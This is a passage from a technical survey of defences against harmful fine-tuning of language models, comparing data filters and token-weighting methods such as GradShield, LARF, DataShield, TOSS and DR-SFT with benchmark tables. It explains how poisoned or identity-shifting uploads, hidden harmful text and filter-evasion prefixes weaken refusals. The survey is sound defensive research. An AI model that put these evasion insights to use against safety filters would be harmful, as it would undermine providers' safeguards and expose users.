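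The weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1 within each batch of $B$ examples, and the software recalculates them at every step. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly they favour high scores. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1, which makes each weight proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities. A batch of three examples might look like this:

| Example | Customer's answer | Stock refusal | Ratio | Weight |
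|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 80% |
| Difficult maths problem | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 5 | 20% |
| Harmful request | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.008% |

The last two answers are equally unlikely, so a rule based on loss alone would give them the same weight. Antibody gives them different weights because a safety-trained model is very unlikely to refuse a maths problem.

The easy question still counts four times as much as the difficult one. Long answers may be at a bigger disadvantage, because the probability of a whole answer falls with every token, and the paper's derivation assumes for simplicity that all answers have similar lengths. If the software doesn't correct for length, a long, harmless answer could get almost no weight in a batch of short ones. This might be one reason for Antibody's poor result on AlpacaEval, where answers are open-ended. With 20% harmful data,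 Antibody's ASR was 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, and GPT-4 preferred its answers less often than those of the undefended model.

The weights also depend on the model continuing to refuse. If the model learns some harmful behaviour despite the weighting, the stock refusal becomes less likely and the harmful answer more likely. Harmful examples then gain weight, which speeds up the harmful learning.

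### Hardening the model first

To prevent this, the provider prepares the model before any customer uses it. This training adds two terms to the ordinary loss on about 5,000 safe examples. These terms require a matching set of harmful requests with compliant answers, which neither SEAL nor the scheduler needs.

One term makes the loss on harmful examples flat around the current weights. It measures how far that loss could fall if the weights moved by a distance of at most $\rho$:

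$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi) \;\approx\; \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \rVert$$

Reducing this term therefore shrinks the gradients that harmful examples will later produce. At each step, the software adds just enough of the term's gradient to guarantee some progress, using a formula much like SPARD's correction. Nguyen and colleagues note that adding a constant amount instead would make the update the same as Booster's.

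The other term trains the model to keep giving stock refusals a high probability even after a simulated harmful training step. This should keep the weights of harmful examples low for longer.

### What each part of Antibody adds

Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. The judge was again the BeaverTails moderation classifier, but they rebuilt the datasets to remove the overlap between training and test requests.

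| Training method | ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flattening only | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flattening and weights | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Flattening, weights and refusal term (Antibody) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Adding the weights after flattening cuts the ASR by about two thirds and lowers accuracy by two points. But because each row builds on the one before, the table doesn't show what the weights would do in a model with ordinary safety training. That matters to a provider that can't or doesn't want to repeat its safety training.

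Another of the paper's experiments partly fills this gap by adding the refusal term to Booster, with no weights during fine-tuning. This lowered Booster's ASR from 9.1% to 5.3% in the same setting. Hardening alone therefore lowers ASR substantially, and the weights probably account for much of the remaining difference between 5.3% and 1.2%.

A provider could also combine Booster with Lisa, so that the model is both hardened in advance and trained on safe examples during fine-tuning. This gave an ASR of 1.3% on the same task, almost identical to Antibody's, but accuracy was only 12.2%. On Gemma-2-9B with SST-2, the combination was safer, with an ASR of 4.1% compared with Antibody's 11.3%. Antibody's advantage over this simpler combination is mostly higher accuracy on the customer's task, but on Qwen-2-7B with GSM8K the combination was more accurate, at 69.1% compared with 67.3%.

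Antibody's fine-tuning stage took 0.46 hours, compared with 0.26 for undefended training. Hardening took 5.8 hours instead of the usual one hour of safety training, but the provider does it only once. Antibody gave weaker protection at high learning rates, and the ASR rose significantly at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default.

As the harmful ratio rose from 0% to 25% on GSM8K, Antibody's ASR stayed between 0.9% and 1.3%, while that of undefended training rose from 2.1% to 27.9%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test higher ratios. Antibody's weights must add up to 1, like the scheduler's, but within each batch of 16 examples. A batch with no benign examples would almost never occur at a ratio of 25%, but at 90% nearly one batch in five would have none, and its harmful examples would share the full weight of the update.

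## GradShield and other filters that score examples before training

A provider can discard harmful examples before training, rather than give them a low weight as Antibody does. How harmful an example looks is a poor guide to how much damage it does in training, so *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that damage from the model's gradients. Its filter kept the ASR at 1% to 2% when up to 30% of the upload was harmful. At higher ratios it needed a second attempt, and when 90% of the upload was harmful, the ASR was still 25% after both attempts. Other researchers look for harmless examples that weaken refusals. Removing those examples reduces the damage but often leaves the model far less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

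### What content filters miss

Hu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples from one of three sources: LAT-Harmful, Anthropic's red-teaming data (attempts to provoke a chatbot), or non-toxic identity-shifting data like the "obedient agent" examples. They then gave each model 100 AdvBench requests and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe.

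| ASR (keywords) | LAT-Harmful | Red-teaming | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The identity-shifting data did far more damage than the toxic red-teaming data, which did little. Training settings may explain part of this difference, because the identity-shifting runs used five epochs instead of three and three times the learning rate.

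A good classifier was almost enough against explicit harm. Llama Guard brought the ASR down to 7%, compared with 4% for the original model, and GradShield did better than Llama Guard by six answers out of 100. SafeInstr, Safe LoRA and SEAL all left the ASR above 90% on this data. GradShield's advantage was clearest on the identity-shifting data, where the content filters' results varied widely across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for OpenAI's filter and 25 for Llama Guard. It is unclear how OpenAI's filter reduced the ASR by 46 points there, since the paper's plot of moderation scores shows no separation between identity-shifting examples and harmless ones.

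A filter that catches most of the harmful examples may still give little protection. When LAT-Harmful was combined with other customer tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) after OpenAI's filter ranged from 52% with GSM8K to 98% with easy science questions. The filter checks each example separately, so it presumably let through a similar number of harmful examples each time, and those few did very different amounts of damage. With GradShield, the ASR was between 0% and 5% on all of these tasks.

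### GradShield's score

Let $S(\theta)$ be a safety score that is higher for safer models. Hu, Huang and colleagues define the harm done by a customer example $x$ as the safety that the model would gain if the provider left it out:

$$h^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta_{\text{without } x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta_{\text{with } x})\big]$$

The averages are over the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Measuring this directly for an upload of 1,100 examples would take at least 1,101 training runs, so the researchers approximate it. By the same first-order reasoning as in SafeGrad, one training step on $x$ changes the safety score by about $-\eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta; x) \cdot \nabla S(\theta)$. Leaving out $x$ removes this change and slightly alters every later step, because the weights are different. Each alteration is of order $\eta^2$, so over $n$ steps they add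 up to an error of order $n\eta^2$.

The harm is therefore approximately

$$h^*(x) \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(\theta; x) \cdot \nabla S(\theta)\big]$$

where the average now also covers the weights the model passes through during training. The full version replaces the plain gradient with the update that the training software would actually make.

Suppose the gradient of the safety score is (0, 2). GradShield scores an example by taking the dot product of this gradient and the example's loss gradient. An example with a loss gradient of (1, 3) scores 6, and one training step on it with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the safety score by about 0.6. An example with a loss gradient of (3, −0.1) has a gradient of about the same length but scores −0.2, so training on it raises the safety score slightly. Unlike SafeGrad, GradShield calculates the dot product for each example instead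 of each batch, and it discards the whole example if the score is too high.

In practice, GradShield computes the score only at the original model's weights. This departs from the definition but probably makes the filter better. If 100 similar examples raise the ASR to 98%, removing one would hardly change the result, so each would have a leave-one-out score close to zero. At the original weights, the model hasn't learned from any of them, so each one gets a high score.

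The safety score also has to be differentiable, which an ASR isn't, because it is a count. Hu, Huang and colleagues use the first token of the model's answer to a harmful request:

$$S = \text{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model begins with "I" (as in "I cannot") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, $S$ is about 4.5. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token for every harmful prompt on two Llama models and for about 85% of them on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on harmful data replaced "I" with "Sure" within 10 to 25 steps.

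A single harmful request is enough to compute the scores. When the researchers scored 500 examples with each of ten requests, the scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine. They also tried to fool the filter by beginning every harmful answer with "I can help with this." With the filter, the ASR was 7%, compared with 1% for the unmodified examples and 100% without a defence. The score therefore reflects more than the first word, although an attacker who designed examples to score low might succeed more often.

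### Finding the cut-off

A provider can't know in advance which scores are too high, since uploads differ. GradShield searches for a cut-off by training and testing models:

1. Fine-tune on the whole upload and test the result. If it is safe enough, release it.
2. Otherwise, score every example with the original model.
3. Fit the scores with one bell curve and with a mixture of two. If two fit much better, set the cut-off at the top of the lower group. If not, set it two standard deviations above the mean.
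4. Fine-tune the original model again on the examples below the cut-off, then test its safety and its performance on the customer's task.
5. If it is unsafe, lower the cut-off. If it is safe but performs poorly, raise it. Then return to step 4.
6. If no model passes both tests within a set number of attempts, refuse the job.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the single-curve rule removes only about 2% of the examples, so honest customers should lose little data. The performance test in step 4 protects them further.

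Hu, Huang and colleagues tested the search on heavily contaminated uploads by replacing dialogue summaries with LAT-Harmful examples while keeping the total at 1,000.

| Harmful ratio | Undefended ASR | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | – |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | – |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The task score stayed between 50% and 54% throughout, compared with 34% for the original model. When 90% of the data is harmful, the correct cut-off would keep only the lowest-scoring tenth of the upload. The first search had almost no effect at this ratio, perhaps because the software keeps each guess away from both ends of the ranking. A provider with a strict safety test wouldn't release the model with an ASR of 25%. It would search again or refuse the job, which seems reasonable for a customer with so much harmful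 data.

Harmless uploads that pass the first test need no scoring. The researchers estimate that scoring a contaminated upload adds 25% to the time of a four-epoch job, excluding the repeated training. A full first run, the scoring and one retraining together take up to 2.25 times as long as an ordinary job, and a second search raises this to as much as 3.25 times.

The scoring model must also still refuse harmful requests. When the researchers used a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones, and models trained on the filtered data became harmful too. The defence depends just as much on the safety test, because an upload that passes it at the start is not filtered. Hu, Huang and colleagues therefore exclude attacks that can evade the test, such as hidden triggers and encrypted text.

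### Which harmless examples do the most damage

GradShield's harmful examples were all either openly harmful or designed to weaken refusals. Ordinary examples can also weaken refusals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that they can evade toxicity filters entirely. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) developed the approach that most later filters build on. They used keywords to remove harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples by how much damage they were likely to do.

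Their main score compares an example's gradient $g(z)$ with two reference gradients:

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The researchers use only the first ten tokens of each answer, and they rescale the gradients because the method otherwise favours short examples.

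GradShield's score is almost a special case of this one. The difference $g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the safe answers minus the log-probability of the harmful ones. For a single request where the safe answer is just "I" and the harmful answer is just "Sure", this equals the gradient of GradShield's safety score. GradShield mainly adds the leave-one-out argument and the search for a cut-off.

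He et al. also tried a score that takes less compute and measures how similar an example's final-layer activations are to those of harmful examples. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and counted answers that GPT-3.5 rated 5 out of 5 for harm.

| 100 training examples | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Activations most like harmful data | 71.0% | 31.8% |
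| Highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%, about the same as training on the most damaging harmless examples in Alpaca. In Dolly, however, the lowest-scoring examples were less safe than random ones, which is a problem because a filter also relies on low scores to identify safe examples.

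The comparison with safe answers was essential. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca only by similarity to harmful gradients, fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the most similar. Guo and colleagues later found that examples unlike harmful data still weakened refusals in Llama-3.1, which is consistent with this result.

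Many of the highest-scoring examples were lists or maths questions. Rewriting the answers to random Alpaca examples as lists raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the content was still harmless. He and colleagues suggest that such examples may shift the start of an answer from "I'm sorry" to a phrase such as "1. The first step is". Training on 100 random GSM8K problems gave an ASR of 41.0%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring problems. Accuracy rose from 18.4% before training to 21.0% with the random problems and 19.2% with the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers consider these two results similar, but the safer set may also have taught the model less.

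### Filters based on activations

Computing a gradient for every example is slow, so two later methods use activations, both aimed at harmless data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), first look for the layer that most affects refusals. They scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refuses. In Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, the most sensitive layer was the 13th. They then score each example by its activation $r$ in that layer:

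$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

One reference activation is averaged over harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other over harmful requests with refusals. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39.0%. Training on random examples raised it to 18.5%, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples reduced it to zero.

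These results show that the ranking finds damaging examples, but a provider needs to know whether the model stays safe when trained on the rest. In a more realistic test, the researchers removed the 2,000 highest-ranked of 10,000 examples from datasets for coding, medicine and maths. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, LARF reduced the ASR by at most six points, and by less than one point on maths data for all three models. Task scores barely changed. Li, Li and colleagues say that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

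Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from a different account of the damage. They found that after harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3's activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model had become more inclined to comply with both. They therefore measure how far each example pushes the model towards compliance. The compliance direction $v$ is the average activation over compliant answers to 100 harmful requests minus the average over refusals of the same requests. The score is

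$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v$$

where $h(y')$ is the average activation for the customer's answer and $h(y)$ is the average for the answer the original model would have given. Generating all those answers would be slow, so the researchers use the activation at the end of the prompt in place of $h(y)$. They take the activations from the layer where $v$ separates compliance from refusal most clearly.

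DataShield's scores differ sharply from a content classifier's. Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 66.8% after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least likely to be unsafe, compared with 37.0% after training on random examples. After training on the 1,000 examples with the lowest DataShield scores, the rate was 2.0%.

They also removed the highest-scoring 20% of the examples from sets of 10,000 and trained on the rest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of direct harmful requests, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

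| Model and data | Original model | No filter | He and colleagues | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 26.8% |
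| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 51.3% |

DataShield had the lowest ASR in every row, though its lead over LARF was often small. Models fine-tuned on filtered Dolly data were still four to five times as likely as the original models to answer harmful requests. The remaining 8,000 examples evidently still weaken refusals, even though no single example stands out.

The results for He and colleagues' method on Llama-3 with Dolly are identical to those for unfiltered Qwen on all three benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The comparison also lacks a model trained on a random 80% of the data, so some of the improvement could come from training on fewer examples.

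Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that high-scoring Dolly examples tended to have long answers and come from open-ended categories, such as brainstorming. Low-scoring ones were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Filtering could therefore remove many of the examples most useful to a customer who wants a model to write long, open-ended answers. The filtering comparison gives no task scores, so it doesn't show how much this would matter. In *Concept Influence* (2026), training a base model on a whole set of assistant conversations raised its chat benchmark score from 38 to 67, but also its score for an "evil" trait from about 0.5 to 2.3. Keeping only the safest examples partly eased this trade-off.

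Activation-based filters are much faster than the alternatives. For 10,000 Alpaca examples, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.17 hours for LARF, 0.5 for DataShield, 3.5 for He and colleagues' gradient-based method and 40 for SEAL.

### Filtering a million examples by gradient

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made gradient scores fast enough for very large datasets. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, calculates gradients only in a model's last four blocks of layers and compresses each layer's gradient to two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$. The similarity between examples $a$ and $b$ is then

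$$s(a, b) = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u_a \cdot u_b)(v_a \cdot v_b)$$

They scored each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training assistants, by its similarity to clusters of unsafe answers from another dataset. Computing the compressed gradients with a model of 0.6 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, named the remaining data SafeTulu, and trained four other models on it. They target harmless-looking data in a developer's own training set, though a provider could apply the same score to uploads.

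The models were tested with GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request, so the ASRs below are not comparable with those for plain requests.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama-3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a model judging content | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
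| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The reductions are consistent but moderate, at 5 to 11 points. Scores on general, coding, maths and medical tests were mostly similar to those of models trained on all the data. Refusals of harmless prompts also changed little, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

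On the smaller Llama model, the ASR fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but it returned to 39.0% when the share reached 40%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that removing too much data discards examples that support safety. This may begin even at 20%, because the filter removed about 40% of two subsets that contain safety training data. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Their score uses no safe reference answers, so the filter may have removed this refusal because its subject matter resembled that of the unsafe answers. Their score still worked better than their version of He and colleagues' score, which does include safe answers.

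Scoring data before training may fail when the damage appears in an unrelated area. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give malicious or deceptive answers on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 matched secure ones by comparing their gradients with those of harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned. When they computed the gradients with those misaligned models, a random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen. With the original models, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, close to the 50% of chance. A provider that scores an upload before training has only the original model, so it could easily miss data like this.

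The provider could instead look for the cause after a trained model fails a safety test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a harmful answer to the training examples behind it. With 250 LAT-Harmful examples mixed into 4,750 from Alpaca, its method identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. GradShield already trains on the whole upload before filtering, so a provider could use that first model for tracing. But the LAT-Harmful examples are openly harmful, and tracing damage to insecure code or ordinary lists may be much harder.

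## TOSS and Dual-Reference SFT: acting on tokens instead of whole examples

The methods in the last two sections filter or weight each example as a whole, even when part of it is useful and part harmful. Suppose a customer uploads a 200-word answer about cleaning products, and one 20-word sentence in it explains how to make a poisonous gas. If the provider drops the example, the model loses 180 words of useful training data, but if the provider keeps it, the model also learns from the harmful sentence. Giving the example a weight of 0.5 halves the contribution of both the useful and the harmful text.

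A whole-example filter's mistakes also go into training in full. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up!*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on data that a safety classifier had screened. With a classifier that misses 3% of a purely harmful dataset, the model's safety score on AdvBench was 79.2%. With one that misses 18%, it was 56.4%. They propose running the classifier on the unfinished answer every few words, which gives a probability $v$ that the answer is safe so far. The loss for each token is then

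$$v \cdot \big(-\log P_\theta(y_t)\big) + (1-v)\,\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is the original model. The model imitates the parts of an answer that look safe and stays close to its original predictions elsewhere.

TOSS and Dual-Reference SFT get their token-by-token signal from a copy of the model that the provider deliberately trains on harmful answers.

### How TOSS scores tokens

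Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, first looked for where in an answer the damage occurs. For each token, they compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model and of a model trained on harmful data. The largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens, where a refusal or a promise to comply begins, but some shifts came later. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss improved safety a little but made the model worse at the customer's task, because many harmless answers give the result straight away.

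TOSS therefore judges every token separately. The provider trains two LoRA copies of the aligned model. The safety-degraded copy learns from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the utility-oriented copy learns from clean examples of the customer's kind of task. The score of a token $y_t$ in the customer's data is

$$S_t = \log \frac{P_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{util}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

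Each token's score is its loss under the utility-oriented copy minus its loss under the degraded copy. A token scores 4.4 if its probability is 0.8 under the degraded copy and 0.01 under the utility-oriented one. A rare technical term scores 0 if its probability is 0.001 under both. A rule based on one model's loss would penalise the technical term because it is hard to predict, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler may penalise whole examples for the same reason.

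The provider then ranks all the answer tokens in the upload together and leaves the top 10% out of the loss. The masked tokens stay in the text, so the model still reads them when it predicts later ones. Because the ranking covers the whole upload, harmful examples lose a large share of their tokens and many benign ones lose almost none. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead masked the same share of tokens in every example, the model was much less safe.

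### Refining the degraded model in TOSS-Pro

TOSS-Pro improves the degraded copy by training it on the most suspicious parts of the upload:

1. Score every token with the current degraded copy.
2. Go down the ranking and collect the examples that the highest-scoring tokens come from, until there are $k$ different examples.
3. Add them to the harmful training set, and train the degraded copy further on the enlarged set.
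4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then score the upload once more and apply the mask.

Two rounds made a large difference when the provider had little harmful data of its own. Li, Liu and colleagues trained the degraded copy of Llama-2-7B on 1,300, 1,000 or 500 harmful examples. They measured win rates as in the SEAL tests, so 50% means no better than undefended training. On HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, TOSS scored 69.9%, 56.0% and 43.8%, while TOSS-Pro scored about 74% at all three sizes. But the upload contained about 22,000 potentially unsafe examples for TOSS-Pro to find. In a mostly harmless upload, step 2 would collect harmless examples and might make the degraded copy a worse detector.

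### TOSS and SEAL at several harmful ratios

The main test fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SEAL's upload, about 20% of which was harmful. TOSS masked 10% of the tokens, and SEAL dropped 10% of the examples. Li, Liu and colleagues then varied the mixture. The table gives win rates over undefended training, measured on HEx-PHI for safety and SlimOrca for the customer's task.

| Harmful ratio | Safety, SEAL | Safety, TOSS | Task, SEAL | Task, TOSS |
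|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.8% | 87.5% | 57.4% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 63.4% | 69.7% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| 50% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 52.5% | 65.7% |
| 70% | 59.9% | 69.5% | 51.3% | 64.5% |

TOSS scored higher on both measures at every ratio of harmful examples tested. Its safety score held steady from 30% to 70%, but that score is relative to an undefended model that presumably gets worse as the ratio rises, so the model trained with TOSS may have become less safe too. Masking 10% of the tokens can't remove most of the harmful text when 70% of the examples are harmful, unless those examples are very short.

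The absolute figures for the 20% mixture are much less impressive. The ASR on HEx-PHI, measured as the share of answers without a refusal phrase, was 87.0% for undefended training, 73.9% for SEAL, 54.5% for TOSS and 43.6% for TOSS-Pro. TOSS-Pro won 93.8% of its comparisons but still failed to refuse more than two in five requests. Some of those answers were probably harmless, since the average harmfulness rating fell from 4.18 to 2.09. Li, Liu and colleagues give no absolute figures for the higher ratios.

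They also ran a test with an ordinary accuracy score, using 45,000 maths problems and 11,000 harmful examples. Accuracy on GSM8K was 58.6% without a defence, 60.6% with SEAL and 63.0% with TOSS. The safety win rates were 53.0% for SEAL and 93.2% for TOSS.

### How much the finer selection contributes

TOSS and SEAL also score data differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by averaging TOSS's scores over each example and dropping the examples with the highest averages, which worked much worse. But averaging hides a single harmful sentence in a long answer, and another way of combining the scores might have done better.

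Results from other teams suggest that how the data is scored matters more than whether a method selects tokens or whole examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, reran several methods on SEAL's upload, with each selection method keeping 90% of the answer tokens. On Llama-3-8B, the average safety win rate was 64.0% for SEAL, 82.1% for TOSS and 82.2% for SQSD, which removes whole examples according to their estimated risk. Their own method, DualSelect, reached 88.0%; it also selects whole examples, but adds a safety gradient to each update. In their tests, TOSS refused 10.4% of harmless requests, compared with about 4.7% for undefended training and 5.8% for DualSelect. Li, Liu and colleagues had measured less than 1%, but on ordinary SlimOrca prompts.

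Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison on Alpaca and Dolly. Their method, also called DataShield but different from the one in the previous section, compares activations in three models with those for safe and unsafe answers. It then either removes the riskiest 20% of examples or masks the riskiest 20% of short text segments. Averaged over four models, the ASR was 15.1% when removing whole examples and 14.9% when masking segments. Finer selection probably helps little on harmless datasets like these because few examples have a distinct harmful part. It should help most when the same example contains both harmful and useful text.

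### From preference pairs to two reference models

A customer can hide harmful training text inside otherwise useful examples, which makes a filter that judges whole examples more likely to accept them. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, by An, Yang and colleagues, proposes Dual-Reference supervised fine-tuning (DR-SFT) for this case.

The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, DPO computes $r = \log(P_\theta / P_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become than under a frozen reference model. It then minimises

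$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the constraint. A customer's upload has only one answer per request, so there is nothing to compare it with. DR-SFT keeps the single answer and uses two reference models instead. The positive reference, $P_+$, is the original aligned model. The negative reference, $P_-$, is a copy trained on 2,500 harmful answers. For each token, the loss is

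$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_+ - \eta\, r_-)\big), \qquad r_\pm = \log\frac{P_\theta}{P_\pm}, \qquad \eta = 1 - 4\min\left(\frac{P_+}{P_+ + P_-},\, \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The control value $\eta$ is −1 when the token is at least as likely under the aligned model as under the harmful copy, and it approaches 1 when the token is far more likely under the harmful copy.

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary training gradient multiplied by $(1-\eta)\,\sigma(\beta(\eta r_- - r_+))$. In the experiments $\beta$ is only 0.001, so the sigmoid is almost exactly one half. DR-SFT then amounts to multiplying each token's ordinary loss by

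$$w = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2P_+}{P_+ + P_-}\right)$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 under the aligned model and 0.8 under the harmful copy gets a weight of 0.025, while a token with the same probability under both keeps its full weight. So although DR-SFT is derived from DPO, the tested version comes close to giving each token a fixed weight. It mostly stops the model learning from harmful tokens, whereas DPO can make a rejected answer less likely.

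DR-SFT's token weight depends on nearly the same ratio as TOSS's score, with the aligned model in place of the utility-oriented copy. But DR-SFT weights each token separately instead of masking a fixed share of the upload, as TOSS does, so the provider doesn't have to guess how much of the data is harmful.

### DR-SFT's results

In the main test, every training example combined GSM8K material with hidden harmful text. One baseline, Constrained SFT, keeps the model close to its original predictions, mainly over the first five tokens of an answer. A GPT-4 model judged the answers to HEx-PHI requests.

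| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ASR | 42.2% | 81.2% | 91.5% |
| Lisa ASR | 22.7% | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| Constrained SFT ASR | 20.3% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| DR-SFT ASR | 1.3% | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| Undefended accuracy | 40.6% | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| DR-SFT accuracy | 38.1% | 74.4% | 64.5% |

DR-SFT was the safest method on every model, with little loss of accuracy, but only Llama-2 ended up reliably safe. DR-SFT's ASR was between 40.9% and 75.4% when the harmful text was in dialogue summaries instead. When only 1% of the GSM8K examples contained hidden harmful text, Qwen's ASR was still 16.3% with DR-SFT, compared with 31.8% without a defence.

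DR-SFT did far better against plainly harmful examples. After training on 100 of them, the three models had ASRs of 1.8% to 3.9%, compared with 87.8% to 95.1% without a defence. The negative reference learned from ordinary harmful requests and answers, so perhaps it detects the same text less well in an unfamiliar setting.

### What each method needs

| | TOSS | DR-SFT | Peng and colleagues' method |
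|---|---|---|---|
| Models besides the one in training | Harmful copy, task copy | Harmful copy, original model | Safety classifier, original model |
| Harmful examples | About 1,300 for Llama-2 | 2,500 | None |
| Clean examples of the task | Yes | No | No |

DR-SFT can work with less harmful data. Cutting the harmful examples from 2,500 to 500 raised the ASR on BeaverTails only from 14.3% to 15.1%, though with 250 it reached 19.8%. A provider could train the harmful copy once for each base model and reuse it for every customer, but TOSS also needs a utility-oriented copy that suits the customer's task.

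An, Yang and colleagues trained DR-SFT's negative reference in 62 seconds and processed about 8,000 maths examples in 52 seconds, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H200 GPUs. Wu, Qi and colleagues found that TOSS took 675 minutes on about 14,000 examples with a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 133 minutes for LARF and 835 for SEAL. DR-SFT and TOSS do similar work, so much of the gap between their times probably comes from the different models and hardware.

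A provider can reuse TOSS's masks for other models that split text into the same tokens. When Wu, Qi and colleagues transferred the masks to models that split text differently, the average ASR was 43.8%, barely below the 48.0% for undefended training.

### What token scores miss

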